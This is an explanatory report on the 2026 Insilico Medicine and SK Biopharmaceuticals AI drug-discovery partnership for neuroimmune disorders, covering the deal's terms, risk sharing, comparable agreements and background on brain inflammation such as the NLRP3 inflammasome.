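# The Insilico Medicine and SK Biopharmaceuticals partnership on AI-designed neuroimmune drugs

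## The two companies, the announcement and the stages of drug discovery

On 22 June 2026, at the biotechnology industry's annual BIO International Convention in San Diego, Insilico Medicine and SK Biopharmaceuticals announced an agreement to search jointly for new drugs against neuroimmune disorders. In these diseases, immune activity damages the nervous system or worsens its decline. Insilico, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, designs drugs with generative AI. SK Biopharmaceuticals is a Korean drug company with one large product, the epilepsy medicine cenobamate, which it sells in the United States as Xcopri.

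The research covers three targets, the molecules in the body, usually proteins, on which drugs act. The companies have not named the targets or any specific diseases. In its release, Insilico Medicine (2026) listed only neuroinflammatory disorders (the class that includes multiple sclerosis), neurodegenerative disorders (the class that includes Parkinson's disease) and rare neurological disorders.

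Insilico will discover, design and optimise the compounds, using its laboratory experience and Pharma.AI, its software suite for choosing targets, designing molecules and planning trials. SK will direct late-stage development and sell any resulting drugs. According to The Korea Herald, SK pays only about $4.5 million at the start, but Insilico could earn more than $2.5 billion if every programme succeeds.

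Reports date the announcement to 21 or 22 June, depending on the time zone. Insilico published the news around midday on 22 June in Hong Kong, when it was still the evening of 21 June in San Diego. Its shares were up more than 13% at about 14:30 Hong Kong time, according to 东方财富网's *最高25亿美元！SK海力士兄弟公司加码AI制药 或用于多靶点创新药开发* (2026). They closed 5.6% higher, while SK's closed 1.7% lower, according to Gordon's *Insilico Medicine, SK Biopharmaceuticals strike $2.5B AI drug discovery deal* (2026).

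### Insilico Medicine

Alex Zhavoronkov founded Insilico in Boston. The company now has its headquarters in Hong Kong and other offices in mainland China and Abu Dhabi, and its parent is a Cayman Islands company. It listed on the main board of the Hong Kong exchange on 30 December 2025. Zhavoronkov chairs the board and is also co-chief executive and chief business officer. Insilico's exchange notice about the SK agreement, issued under its Chinese name, 英矽智能 (2026), lists eight directors, of whom only Zhavoronkov and Feng Ren are executives.

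Insilico runs some drug programmes itself and licenses others out. It also offers Pharma.AI in fields outside medicine, such as agriculture and advanced materials. Rentosertib, its best-known drug, is in Phase 2 trials for a disease that scars the lungs. The company's licensing business grew quickly after its stock market listing. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico lands heavily backloaded $2.5B AI drug discovery deal with SK Biopharm* lists agreements worth up to $2.75 billion with Eli Lilly, up to $888 million with the French company Servier on cancer, and up to $120 million with China's Qilu Pharmaceutical on heart and metabolic disease. Taiwan's TaiGen holds the Greater China rights to an Insilico drug for anaemia in people with kidney disease, according to *英矽智慧與SK Biopharmaceuticals結盟 AI助攻神經免疫藥物研發估值25億美元* (康, 2026).

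Two of the recent agreements concern the brain. In January 2026 Insilico agreed to split the rights to one of its compounds with Hygtia Therapeutics, a company in China's Fosun Pharma group. The compound enters the brain and blocks NLRP3, a protein that helps trigger inflammation, and the partners are developing it first for Parkinson's disease. In March Insilico added a second compound to an existing agreement on neurological diseases with Tenacia Biotechnology, another Chinese company. Insilico had some experience with drugs for the nervous system, and with inflammation there, before SK signed.

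The SK agreement starts at an earlier stage than Insilico's agreement with Lilly. Lilly took exclusive worldwide licences to oral drugs that Insilico had already brought to the preclinical stage, whereas Insilico still has to find the compounds for SK.

Zhavoronkov told Gordon that Korean companies accept somewhat more risk in return for very new science, particularly in neuroimmunology, which he said could become a "trillion-dollar opportunity". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the comment suggests that Insilico expects SK to pursue targets that more cautious partners would pass over.

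### SK Biopharmaceuticals

SK Biopharmaceuticals belongs to SK Group, one of Korea's large family-controlled conglomerates, or chaebol. Its best-known sister company is SK hynix, which makes memory chips and supplies Nvidia. At the signing, SK Biopharmaceuticals' president, Lee Dong-hoon, told reporters that Insilico's chief executive had joked about getting hynix chips through the partnership. Lee thought hynix might give some help but said the remark "could be just a saying".

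SK's standing rests on cenobamate. The company needed almost 30 years to bring the drug to market because, in Lee's account, it did everything from development to sales itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved cenobamate in 2019, and SK became the first Korean company to develop a new drug independently and sell it in the United States. Korean companies more often license a new drug to a larger foreign firm and earn fees from it. SK kept the US rights and built its own sales and marketing organisation there, which now has about 150 people (이, 2026, *글로벌 직판나선 K-바이오, 최대실적 찍으며 수익성 극대화 본궤도*). Elsewhere it uses partners such as Dong-A ST, another Korean company, which handles the drug in 30 countries, including Korea.

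Selling direct is expensive at first but profitable later, because the sales force costs about the same however much it sells. SK has reached the profitable stage. Its sales rose from 227.9 billion won in the first quarter of 2026 to 247.4 billion in the second and 258.4 billion (roughly $180 million) in the third. Operating profit rose from 89.8 billion won to 97.1 billion and then 116.3 billion (이, 2026, *SK바이오팜, 신약 하나로 연매출 1조 눈앞…美 직판 성과 본격화*). Third-quarter sales were about a third higher than a year earlier, and operating profit was about two-thirds higher. US sales of cenobamate were $441 million in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025, and SK expects the full-year total to be near the top of its forecast range of $550 million to $580 million.

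Nearly all of this comes from one drug. 황 (2026) calculated in *SK바이오팜, 세노바메이트 현금으로 후속 투자 실탄 마련* that US sales of cenobamate made up 86.5% of SK's revenue in the third quarter. Once cenobamate's patents expire, other manufacturers can sell cheaper copies of the product that funds the rest of the company. Lee was already looking for a second product at the 2024 BIO convention, and said the way to use the US sales force was to add more epilepsy drugs, preferably one SK could sell immediately, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Biopharm "Establishing Research Base in the US"* (2024).

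SK found a candidate for that role in August 2026, two months after the Insilico announcement. It agreed to license opakalim, an epilepsy drug in late-stage trials, from the American company Biohaven, and the two companies set 3 December as the closing date. SK owes $400 million in upfront payments for opakalim and a related discovery platform, nearly ninety times its upfront payment to Insilico. In September it also licensed a possible Parkinson's drug from the Korean company 1ST Biotherapeutics in an agreement worth up to 430.8 billion won (황, 2026, *SK바이오팜, 최대 4300억 규모 파킨슨병 신약 후보물질 도입*).

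The Insilico agreement is a small, early-stage investment compared with these purchases. Opakalim could reach patients within a few years if its trials succeed, while the work with Insilico is a search for drugs for the following decade. SK also plans to file two or three requests to begin human trials in 2027, according to *SK바이오팜, 분기 영업익 1000억 돌파···두 번째 제품 도입·후속 신약 투자 속도* (현, 2026). Those requests are unlikely to involve compounds from the Insilico research, since SK estimates that the preclinical work will take two years.

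### Why SK wanted the agreement

Lee explained his reasons at a press briefing in San Diego on 22 June. He said SK could repeat the method that produced cenobamate, but that this would take a decade or longer. He proposed two other routes, AI and "open innovation", the industry's term for bringing in research from outside partners. The Insilico agreement combines the two. 노 (2026) reported in *"세노바메이트 성공 경험 확장"…SK바이오팜, 차세대 신약 발굴* that SK had been talking to several AI companies since the beginning of the year before it chose Insilico.

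SK had used AI before, though not to find drugs. In 2025 SK and the Brazilian company Eurofarma set up a joint venture that uses AI to detect and predict seizures from brain-wave recordings. That year SK also signed a preliminary agreement with the AI company PhnyX Lab to automate some of the work needed to start clinical trials.

Hwang Seon-gwan, SK's chief technology officer and head of drug research, called the new arrangement an "Extended R&D Lab", in which SK's scientists work alongside Insilico's platform rather than simply commissioning research from it. The Korean business daily 헤럴드경제 (2026) reported that SK intends to collect the molecular designs, the software's predictions and the experimental results, and use them to build its own capability. If that works, SK gains something even from a programme that never produces a drug, though this depends on what data the contract lets SK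 keep and reuse.

SK's epilepsy research deals with the balance between signals that excite nerve cells and signals that inhibit them. Hwang said SK chose neuroimmunology to move into different biology while staying in the central nervous system (CNS), the brain and spinal cord. He said each of the three targets could lead to treatments for several diseases, and he compared the plan to Lyrica, a drug that began as an epilepsy treatment and was later used for nerve pain and anxiety. The comparison is generous, because Lyrica's maker had a working compound to test in further diseases, and SK and Insilico have yet to announce one.

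SK calls its second route, outside partnerships, the "East-West Bridge". Lee thinks companies in Korea and the rest of Asia produce good early research but lack the operations SK has already built to test and sell drugs in the United States. SK would bring in their compounds, develop them and sell them through its American organisation. SK has opened a space for visiting biotechnology firms at its New Jersey office, with support from two Korean public agencies, one for trade and one for the health industry.

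Insilico suits this plan because it is an Asian company that can offer laboratory work and has no American sales force to compete with SK's. Its location may also account for some of its speed. Zhavoronkov told Gordon that a company using China as a platform gains two years at the preclinical stage, so it is harder to tell how much of any time saved is due to the software.

SK's ability to sell the resulting drugs in America is less certain. Its sales staff know the doctors who treat epilepsy, which is why in 2024 Lee wanted another epilepsy drug for them to sell. Mostly other specialists would prescribe a drug for multiple sclerosis, for example. SK would still have its experience with American regulators, insurers and distribution, but it might have to hire and train much of its sales force again.

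### From target to approval

A drug programme goes through stages, and its developers must answer a different question in each one before starting the next, which is usually more expensive.

Drug discovery starts with the **target**. Researchers need some reason to think changing the target's activity will change the disease. They may find that people with a particular version of a gene fall ill less often, or that mice without the target protein suffer less damage. Gathering such evidence is called validation. It remains provisional until a drug has worked in patients, which is a particular problem for brain diseases because many have no close equivalent in animals.

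A **hit** is a compound that acts on the target in a laboratory test. Researchers traditionally find hits by screening a large collection of stored compounds, often hundreds of thousands of them. Generative software instead proposes new structures, and chemists make and test the most promising. A hit may still be far too weak to use as a drug, or it may act on many other proteins.

Chemists then try to turn the hit into a **lead**, a compound worth improving further. A lead has to be reasonably potent, have little effect on most other proteins, and last long enough in the body to work. The chemists then make many variants of it. A change that makes the molecule more potent may also make it less soluble or more toxic, so much of the work consists of compromises. A drug for the brain usually also has to cross the blood–brain barrier, the sealed lining of brain blood vessels, which keeps most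 drugs out.

The best compound becomes the **preclinical candidate**, the one that goes into formal safety studies. By this point it should have worked in animals, or in the closest available substitute for the disease, at a dose the animals tolerate. Chemists should also be able to make more than milligrams of it. Insilico reports reaching this stage in 12 to 18 months on average, after making and testing 60 to 200 molecules per programme.

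The company then runs the studies that a regulator wants to see before anyone takes the drug. These normally include toxicity tests in two animal species, one of them not a rodent, and checks for damage to DNA and for effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system. The company must also show that it can make the drug to a consistent standard. It submits all this in an **investigational new drug application (IND)**, its request to begin testing in people. In the United States, the company may start 30 days after filing unless the FDA objects. At this stage it has to show that the planned trial is reasonably safe, but not that the drug works in humans.

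Insilico Medicine counts 31 preclinical candidates since 2021, and 13 of them have received IND approval or clearance. Some of the other 18 may still be in safety studies, and the company or its partners may have dropped others, but the company's release does not separate the two groups.

Human testing has three main phases:

- **Phase 1** usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. It has to establish which doses people tolerate and how the body absorbs and clears the drug.
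- **Phase 2** gives the drug to patients, up to several hundred of them. Researchers look for a suitable dose and for proof of concept, the first evidence in patients that the drug has the intended effect on the disease.
- **Phase 3** typically involves several hundred to several thousand patients. It compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, and it has to show a benefit that is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger numbers also bring out side effects too rare for earlier trials to catch.

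For **approval**, the regulator reviews the whole record, including the manufacturing, and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks in a particular disease. Approval covers only that disease, so if SK wants to market one compound for several conditions, as Hwang hopes, it will generally need convincing trials in each.

The stages also overlap more than the list suggests. A company can face preclinical questions again years later, when it has far more money at stake. Opakalim had already reached Phase 3 when the FDA asked in September 2026 for more safety data on a substance that the body makes from the drug, because of findings in non-clinical tests. Some of the drug's trials stopped enrolling new patients.

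Neither Insilico's release nor its exchange notice specifies the stage at which a compound passes to SK. The release assigns SK "late-stage development", but many in the industry would apply that phrase only to the later clinical trials, which would leave the IND and Phase 1 assigned to neither company. Zhavoronkov was more specific when he called Insilico's contribution a "target-to-candidate engine", which puts the end of its main work at the preclinical candidate. SK's scientists would take part before that point, in the joint laboratory that Hwang described, and SK would lead after it. On this reading, SK takes on the human trials, which account for most of the time and cost of developing a drug.

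## What the contract pays, who owns the drugs and who bears the risk

Insilico's announcements left it unclear who would take a compound from the laboratory into its first human trial. According to SK's account in *SK BIOPHARMACEUTICALS and Insilico to Jointly Research New CNS Drugs Using AI* (Kim, 2026), the companies will do joint research through the preclinical stage, and SK will then run clinical development, manufacturing and sales itself. SK will therefore run Phase 1 as well as the later trials. The IND falls between the preclinical and clinical stages, but SK would normally file it because it will own the compounds.

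SK pays Insilico some of the money in advance, but most of it depends on results. The upfront payment is due when the contract takes effect, and Insilico keeps it whatever the results. SK owes a milestone payment only if a programme reaches an agreed scientific, regulatory or sales event. If a drug reaches the market, SK also pays a royalty, which is a percentage of the drug's net sales. The headline value in the announcements is the upfront payment plus every possible milestone payment.

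| Term | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Headline value | Up to $2.5725 billion (about 3.95 trillion won) |
| Upfront payment | $4.5 million (6.9 billion won), non-refundable |
| Milestone payments | Up to $2.568 billion, for development, regulatory and sales events |
| Royalties | A single-digit percentage of net sales, on top of the headline value |
| Scope | Three targets, not named |
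| Joint research | Through the preclinical stage |
| Ownership of the drug candidates | SK |
| Rights to develop and sell them | SK, exclusive and worldwide |

Kim gives the headline value and the ownership terms. Kim converts the amounts at 1,535 won to the dollar, the rate on 22 June, when SK's board approved the agreement. Herald Business (2026) reports that the upfront payment is non-refundable and that milestones account for the other $2.568 billion. The size of the royalty comes from Insilico's notice to the Hong Kong exchange, issued under its Chinese name, 英矽智能.

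The headline value excludes royalties, because the upfront payment and the milestones in SK's figures already add up to exactly $2.5725 billion. The wording of that notice could suggest that royalties are included, as could the summary by Ropes & Gray, the law firm that advised SK.

A single-digit royalty could range from 1% to just under 10%. If one of the new drugs matched cenobamate's current US sales of roughly $565 million a year, Insilico would receive about $6 million to $56 million a year in royalties from it.

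The announcements do not list the milestone events or show how the money is divided among the three targets. In such agreements, the events usually include choosing a preclinical candidate, starting each phase of human trials, winning approval in a major market, and passing certain annual sales thresholds.

### SK's $4.5 million and Insilico's $18 million

SK reported an upfront payment of $4.5 million. Insilico told its shareholders that it could receive up to $18 million in "upfront and near-term milestone payments", and SK's lawyers used the same figure. If the $18 million includes the $4.5 million upfront, SK will pay the remaining amount, up to $13.5 million, only if the research reaches certain early milestones.

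Neither company's announcement defines "near-term". Kim reported that some payments depend on progress in discovering candidates, so the $13.5 million is probably for laboratory results, such as a good lead or a preclinical candidate. An equal split would come to $4.5 million per target.

Some of the trade press missed the distinction. BioSpace and pharmaphorum's *Insilico and SK Bio forge $2.5bn AI neuroimmunity alliance* (2026) both reported an $18 million upfront payment, four times the real amount. After the convention, Insilico Medicine (2026) also blurred the distinction in a summary of its week in San Diego. It put the "up to $18 million" under the heading "Upfront Commitments", although the next sentence mentioned milestones.

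The upfront payment is about 0.17% of the headline value. Adding all the near-term milestone payments brings the total to $18 million, or about 0.7%, so more than 99% of the headline value depends on later events.

### What it means that SK owns the compounds

Drug companies often license a compound instead of buying it. The licensee may develop and sell the drug, but the company that discovered it keeps the patents. If the licensee drops the drug, the rights often return to that company, which can look for another partner.

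SK will own the candidates from the Insilico research. It could license or sell them to another company, or stop work on them because its priorities had changed. If it stopped, Insilico would lose the remaining milestone payments even if the compound was sound. Contracts can protect the discoverer, for example by requiring the owner to make reasonable efforts to develop the drug or by letting the discoverer take back an abandoned one. The announced terms include neither protection, though the full contract may.

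Insilico keeps its Pharma.AI software, and SK gets the compounds the software produces. SK would need a new agreement, or an extension of this one, for Insilico to work on further targets. SK's president, Lee Dong-hoon, clearly has further work in mind, since he called the partnership a platform the companies could reuse whenever they identify a new target.

### How the terms compare with other agreements

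Insilico's agreement with Eli Lilly is a useful comparison because it has the same seller and a similar headline value. Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026) put the upfront payments at $115 million, with tiered royalties on sales. SK's purchases in the following months are also useful comparisons. They include opakalim, the epilepsy drug from Biohaven, and a compound for Parkinson's disease for which 1ST Biotherapeutics (2026) gave a maximum value of $314.8 million.

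| Agreement | What the buyer receives | Upfront payment | Headline value | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK and Insilico, June 2026 | Compounds still to be discovered for three targets | $4.5 million | $2.5725 billion | 0.17% |
| SK and 1ST Biotherapeutics, September 2026 | A Parkinson's compound series, before the choice of a preclinical candidate | 2.5 billion won (about $1.8 million) | 430.8 billion won ($314.8 million) | 0.6% |
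| Lilly and Insilico, March 2026 | Oral drugs at the preclinical stage | $115 million | $2.75 billion | 4.2% |
| SK and Biohaven, August 2026 | An epilepsy drug in late-stage trials, and the related discovery platform | $400 million | $795 million | 50% |

The share paid upfront rises with the drug's stage of development. Four agreements are too few to establish a going rate, and three of them involve SK, but the pattern fits how buyers value drugs.

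Suppose a drug would be worth $1 billion to its owner at approval. If it has a 5% chance of approval, 12 years from now, its expected value at that point is $50 million, which a buyer who discounts future money at 10% a year would value at about $16 million today. If the drug has a 50% chance and approval is three years away, the same calculation gives about $376 million. (These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any of the drugs here.) The buyer must also subtract the cost of the remaining research and trials, which is much greater for the early drug and could easily exceed $16 million.

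A buyer therefore has little reason to pay much upfront for an early programme. The seller may believe that its compounds are much better than average, and milestone payments let the two sides make a deal without agreeing on this, because the seller gets paid later if it is right.

Factors other than a drug's stage also influence the price. Lilly had worked with Insilico since 2023, so it had some experience of the company's research before it paid $115 million. Biohaven needed money: Jensen (2026), in *Biohaven trades cash for ‘upside’ with $795M epilepsy drug deal*, described its dwindling bank account after a series of research setbacks and quoted an analyst who found the transaction "surprising". Insilico had listed on the stock market six months before the SK agreement, so it was probably better able to wait for its money.

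#### 1ST Biotherapeutics

The agreement with 1ST is the closest in stage to the Insilico one. The compound, 1ST-104, is an oral drug that blocks LRRK2 and c-Abl, two enzymes that researchers have linked to Parkinson's disease. 1ST is leading the studies to choose a preclinical candidate, and SK will then consider whether to prepare for human trials.

According to 황, SK pays 2.5 billion won upfront, up to 72.5 billion won as the drug passes through research, development and launch, and up to $260 million (about 355.8 billion won) if net sales reach agreed levels. Sales milestones therefore make up about 83% of the headline value, and SK would owe them only after the drug had completed every trial, won approval and sold well.

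If the Insilico milestones follow a similar pattern, more than $2 billion of the $2.5725 billion depends on sales. This is a guess based on one other contract, but the same buyer negotiated both within three months.

SK also bought 3 billion won of shares in 1ST, more than it paid upfront for the drug. If 1ST-104 fails, SK will still own the shares, whose value also depends on 1ST's other work. The announced terms of the Insilico agreement don't include a share purchase.

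#### Opakalim

SK took a much larger risk on opakalim. It signed the agreement on 26 August, before the main trials had produced results, as Kim (2026) noted at the time in *SK BIOPHARMACEUTICALS to Acquire New Epilepsy Drug ‘Opakalim’*. About two weeks later, SK disclosed that the FDA's request for more safety data had come with a partial clinical hold, which stopped new enrolment but let patients already in the trials keep taking the drug.

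The FDA's concern was a toxic effect in rats, which SK said it had found and reviewed before signing. SK's outside advisers, who included former FDA reviewers, thought the effect was probably specific to rodents. Lee (2026), in *SK biopharmaceuticals says $400 mil. opakalim payment awaits FDA hold resolution*, reported that SK had paid none of the upfront money by 11 September. The companies were then discussing whether to complete the deal after the FDA lifted the hold, which Biohaven expected in October or November.

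The FDA did not lift the hold in that time, and SK went ahead anyway. 현 (2026), in *SK바이오팜, 오파칼림 도입 막바지···"FDA 임상 보류와 별개*, reported that the companies had decided to separate the closing from the hold to reduce the risks of further delay. Biohaven (2026) announced the closing on 3 December. SK paid $350 million and owes the other $50 million in a year. The remaining $395 million of the headline value is in milestone payments, some of which go to Knopp Biosciences, the drug's original developer. SK and Biohaven will share any extra costs caused by the hold.

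The hold was still in place on 4 December, and Biohaven was still preparing the additional data, according to *임상 불확실성에도 1조 베팅... SK바이오팜이 오파칼림을 택한 이유* (황, 2026). One of the two main trials, RISE3, had finished enrolling patients in June, and SK hopes for its first results by the end of the year. If those results are poor, SK will already have paid $350 million for the drug. SK accepted a risk of loss on opakalim that its agreement with Insilico avoids, presumably because it needs a second product for its American sales force much sooner than Insilico could supply one.

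### What the headline value is worth

Fierce Biotech called the Insilico agreement "heavily backloaded", pharmaphorum called it "back-ended", and *SK Biopharm taps Insilico in $2.5B AI CNS drug discovery deal* (Chu, 2026) called it "milestone-heavy". These terms describe the agreement more than they criticize it, but the $2.5725 billion figure does deserve criticism.

Insilico would receive the full amount only if all three programmes reached every milestone, including the highest sales targets. In that total, a dollar due in 2040 counts as much as a dollar due next year. The total is also not adjusted for the chance of failure, which is high for any drug at this stage.

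Some less perfect outcomes are easy to calculate if the milestones divide equally among the targets, at $856 million each:

- If all three programmes fail before the first milestone, Insilico receives $4.5 million.
- If all three pass the near-term milestones and then fail, it receives $18 million.
- If one programme reaches every milestone and the other two stop after the near-term ones, it receives about $870 million, plus royalties.

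The last of these would be an excellent result for both companies, and it comes to about a third of the headline value.

The comparison with Lilly also suggests that headline values are a poor way to rank agreements. The Lilly deal's headline value is only 7% higher than SK's, but Lilly paid more than 25 times as much upfront because it got drugs that already existed.

Insilico has nevertheless emphasized the larger number. In its convention summary, it called the SK agreement "record-breaking", though the Lilly agreement three months earlier had a higher headline value. The record described later in the same release covers only partners based in the Asia-Pacific region.

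The headline value limits what SK can owe apart from royalties, and it gives a rough idea of how valuable the drugs would have to be for SK to pay that much. At the current rate, $2.5725 billion is more than four years of cenobamate's US sales, so most of the money would have to come from the new drugs.

SK defends the terms as a way to limit its risk. Kim reported that the company said it had kept the initial payment low and tied the rest to progress in discovery and development. This is a good argument for SK's shareholders. The upfront payment of 6.9 billion won is less than six days of SK's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, so SK will have spent little if Pharma.AI turns out to be no better than ordinary methods at finding drugs for the brain.

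But the argument supports a small upfront payment and has little to do with whether $2.5725 billion fairly describes the agreement. To estimate what the contract is worth today, an investor in Insilico should start with the $4.5 million, add whatever part of the next $13.5 million seems likely, and heavily discount the rest.

### What each side loses if a programme fails

The cost of failure depends on when it happens.

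If a programme fails in the laboratory, SK loses the programme's share of the upfront payment, any early milestones it has paid, and its own scientists' time. Insilico loses the work that SK's payments have not covered, which could be a substantial part of the total. Divided equally, the upfront payment is $1.5 million per target. Insilico says it normally makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme, so that is $7,500 to $25,000 per molecule, some of which would have to cover animal studies and salaries over a year or more. The announced terms do not mention separate payment for research costs. Without it, Insilico is probably relying on the near-term milestones to cover much of its spending, and bears the loss if it misses them.

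Insilico also gives up the chance to use the same chemists and laboratory time for its own drugs. Because SK owns the candidates, Insilico may be unable to continue a failed programme on its own, even if its scientists think they can fix the problem.

Once human trials begin, most of the risk moves to SK. A single Phase 2 trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, several times SK's upfront payment, and SK pays for it whether or not the drug works. Tying payments to results limits what SK owes Insilico, but not what SK spends on trials. If the drug fails, Insilico keeps any milestone payments it has already earned and loses only the later ones and some of its reputation.

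SK also has to pay for development milestones on drugs that may never reach the market. If the contract includes a milestone for starting Phase 2, for example, SK owes that money even if the trial later shows that the drug doesn't work. The sales milestones are safer for SK because they fall due only once the drug is bringing in revenue.

This division of risk gives the companies somewhat different interests when a compound leaves the laboratory. Insilico benefits if its compound is accepted as a preclinical candidate, particularly if a payment depends on it, while SK benefits from rejecting a weak compound before it reaches expensive trials. SK has some protection because, according to Kim, it will lead the research direction and the validation at each stage, starting with the initial search for candidates. Insilico needs the contract to define each milestone clearly, so that SK cannot delay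 a payment by asking for another experiment.

### The "Extended R&D Lab"

SK expects the "Extended R&D Lab" arrangement to give it data as well as compounds. It runs the project through its Open Innovation Center, which handles outside research, and this is the centre's first project to use AI for drug discovery. SK hopes the work will lower the cost of early research and nearly halve the time it takes.

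Kim said SK plans to keep the designs, predictions and test results, as well as structure–activity data, which record how each change to a molecule alters its effect on the target.

The comparisons between predictions and results may be the most useful part. Suppose the software predicts that a compound will enter the brain, but an animal test finds that hardly any of it does. One such error means little, but after a few hundred molecules SK's chemists would know which predictions they can rely on and which they should check early. They could also use the data to train or correct their own software. Failed compounds are valuable for this because a model trained only on successes has little information about what to avoid.

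Three programmes of 60 to 200 molecules each would yield data on 180 to 600 compounds, which is a small set for training a general model of drug behaviour. The data would be most useful for further work on the same three targets. SK would also have Pharma.AI's predictions but not the software itself, so it would need other software to make predictions about new molecules.

Insilico has similar ambitions. Zhavoronkov told Gordon, "The more I scale, the better my AI gets," and added that he wanted to reach a point where nobody could compete. That suggests Insilico hopes to learn from its partners' programmes, but the announced terms do not cover whether it may reuse the SK results to improve Pharma.AI. If it is allowed to, SK's experiments could help Insilico's other customers, including some that develop competing brain drugs.

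SK has since also applied the "Extended R&D Lab" name to its agreement with 1ST, under which 1ST does the research to choose a candidate and SK then decides whether to continue. This is close to an ordinary licensing arrangement. The term seems to cover most kinds of outside research that SK might later bring into its pipeline, so the name alone is not evidence of unusually close cooperation with Insilico.

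### After the signing

When SK announced the agreement with 1ST on 17 September, 황's report listed the Insilico research among SK's outside research projects for the year, without naming a target or describing any results.

If work began at the signing, Insilico's own average of 12 to 18 months from the start of a programme to a preclinical candidate would put the first candidate between June and December 2027. A near-term milestone payment could come sooner, and would show that at least one programme had met a standard SK had agreed to pay for. The companies have a commercial reason to keep the targets secret until they have filed patents on the compounds.

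## How immune activity harms the brain, and which targets have been tried

SK and Insilico have not named their three targets, so outsiders cannot judge them directly. But drug companies have been trying for decades to treat nervous system diseases by acting on the immune system, and their results give some idea of which kinds of target tend to work.

### The immune system in the brain

The brain has its own immune cells, called **microglia**. They swallow dead cells and debris, and remove unneeded connections between nerve cells. When they meet an infection or injury, they multiply and release substances that kill microbes. These substances can also damage healthy nerve cells if the reaction lasts for months or years.

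**Astrocytes** are star-shaped support cells that feed nerve cells, help keep the blood–brain barrier sealed, and clear glutamate, a signalling chemical that is toxic in excess. After an injury, they form a scar that contains the damage. Prolonged inflammation can impair these functions, and some astrocytes then release substances that kill nerve cells.

Other immune cells arrive from the blood. The barrier keeps most of them out of healthy brain tissue, but more get in during an infection. **T cells** recognise fragments of particular proteins. Some kill infected cells, and others direct the rest of the immune response. **B cells** can mature into cells that make **antibodies**, proteins that stick to one specific molecule and mark whatever carries it for attack. B cells also show protein fragments to T cells and release inflammatory signals, so they can do harm without making antibodies.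 In an autoimmune disease, these cells or antibodies attack part of the patient's own body.

**Complement** is a group of several dozen proteins, most of them in the blood. When antibodies attach to a microbe, complement proteins gather there in a chain reaction, attract immune cells and punch holes in the microbe's membrane. They can do the same to a human cell if antibodies attach to it by mistake. The developing brain also uses complement to label surplus connections for microglia to remove. In mice with an Alzheimer's-like disease, this process removes connections the animals still need.

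Cells coordinate all this with **cytokines**, small signalling proteins. Interleukin-1β (IL-1β) and tumour necrosis factor (TNF) generally increase inflammation, and interleukin-10 generally reduces it. Most cytokines have more than one effect. TNF, for example, can injure nerve cells but also helps repair myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres.

### The NLRP3 inflammasome

An inflammasome is a cluster of proteins that forms inside a cell in response to danger. The best-studied kind forms around a protein called NLRP3, in microglia and in immune cells elsewhere in the body. It usually needs two signals to activate, which makes it less likely to do so when there is no danger.

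1. **Priming.** A receptor on the cell detects a danger signal, such as a piece of a bacterium or a clump of misfolded protein. The cell responds by making more NLRP3 and an inactive form of IL-1β.
2. **Activation.** A second signal shows that something is damaging the cell or its neighbours. Dying cells may leak ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside them, or a clump of protein may burst the compartment in which the cell is trying to digest it. Many such events let potassium flow out of the cell. NLRP3 responds to the loss, although researchers still disagree about exactly how.
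3. **Assembly.** Several NLRP3 molecules join together and attract a connecting protein called ASC. The ASC molecules form long filaments, which collect many copies of an inactive enzyme, caspase-1.
4. **Caspase-1.** The crowded copies of caspase-1 cut and activate one another.
5. **Cutting.** Active caspase-1 trims IL-1β into its working form. It also cuts another protein, gasdermin D.
6. **Release and cell death.** Pieces of gasdermin D form pores in the cell's outer membrane, and IL-1β escapes through them. If the cell cannot repair the pores, it swells and bursts, a form of death known as pyroptosis.

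The released IL-1β acts on astrocytes and blood vessels, loosens the blood–brain barrier and attracts more immune cells. The burst cell also releases ATP and clumps of ASC, which can start the same process in neighbouring cells. In an infection, the reaction normally fades once the microbes are gone. Microglia have much more trouble clearing misfolded proteins, so the reaction may continue for years in a neurodegenerative disease.

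Existing drugs that block IL-1β are large proteins that barely enter the brain, and they do not prevent the cell from bursting. A small molecule that blocks NLRP3 could stop both IL-1β release and cell bursting while leaving other inflammasomes able to respond to infection. Insilico's ISM8969, which it shares with Hygtia, is meant to do this. Neither Insilico nor SK has said whether NLRP3 is one of the targets in their agreement.

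Rare inherited diseases show that this pathway can harm the human nervous system. People born with an overactive form of NLRP3 have repeated fevers, and the worst affected also have chronic inflammation of the membranes around the brain and lose their hearing. Drugs that block IL-1 relieve many of their symptoms. The evidence in Parkinson's disease is weaker. Blocking NLRP3 protects nerve cells in mice, and researchers have found active inflammasomes in patients' brains after death, but this finding cannot show whether the inflammation came before or after the damage.

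### Where the immune system is a cause, and where researchers disagree

The case for blaming the immune system differs greatly among the three groups of disorders in the partners' announcement.

**Multiple sclerosis (MS)**, which affects about 2.9 million people, is the main example of a neuroinflammatory disease. Immune cells enter the brain and spinal cord from the blood and strip the myelin from nerve fibres. About 85% of patients start with a relapsing form, in which symptoms flare up for days or weeks and then partly or fully recede. The others have primary progressive MS, which worsens steadily from the start. Many people with relapsing MS later enter a similar phase, called secondary progressive MS.

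Immune activity is known to cause the relapses, but its role in the slow worsening is less certain. Many researchers think that microglia and trapped B cells sustain a "smouldering" inflammation behind the blood–brain barrier, where most existing drugs have little effect. Nerve fibres that have lost their myelin may also die slowly regardless of immune activity.

**Neuromyelitis optica** is a rare disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. Most patients have antibodies to aquaporin-4, a water channel on astrocytes. Once the antibodies attach, complement destroys the astrocytes, which damages nearby nerve cells. Researchers confirmed complement's role in the PREVENT trial of eculizumab, a drug that blocks the final steps of complement. Three of 96 patients on eculizumab had a relapse, compared with 20 of 47 on placebo.

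Researchers disagree most about the role of immune activity in neurodegenerative disorders. In **Parkinson's disease**, dopamine-producing nerve cells die, and clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein build up in the brain. Microglia near the dying cells are unusually active, and some patients have T cells that recognise alpha-synuclein. But microglia would react to dying cells even if they had not helped kill them.

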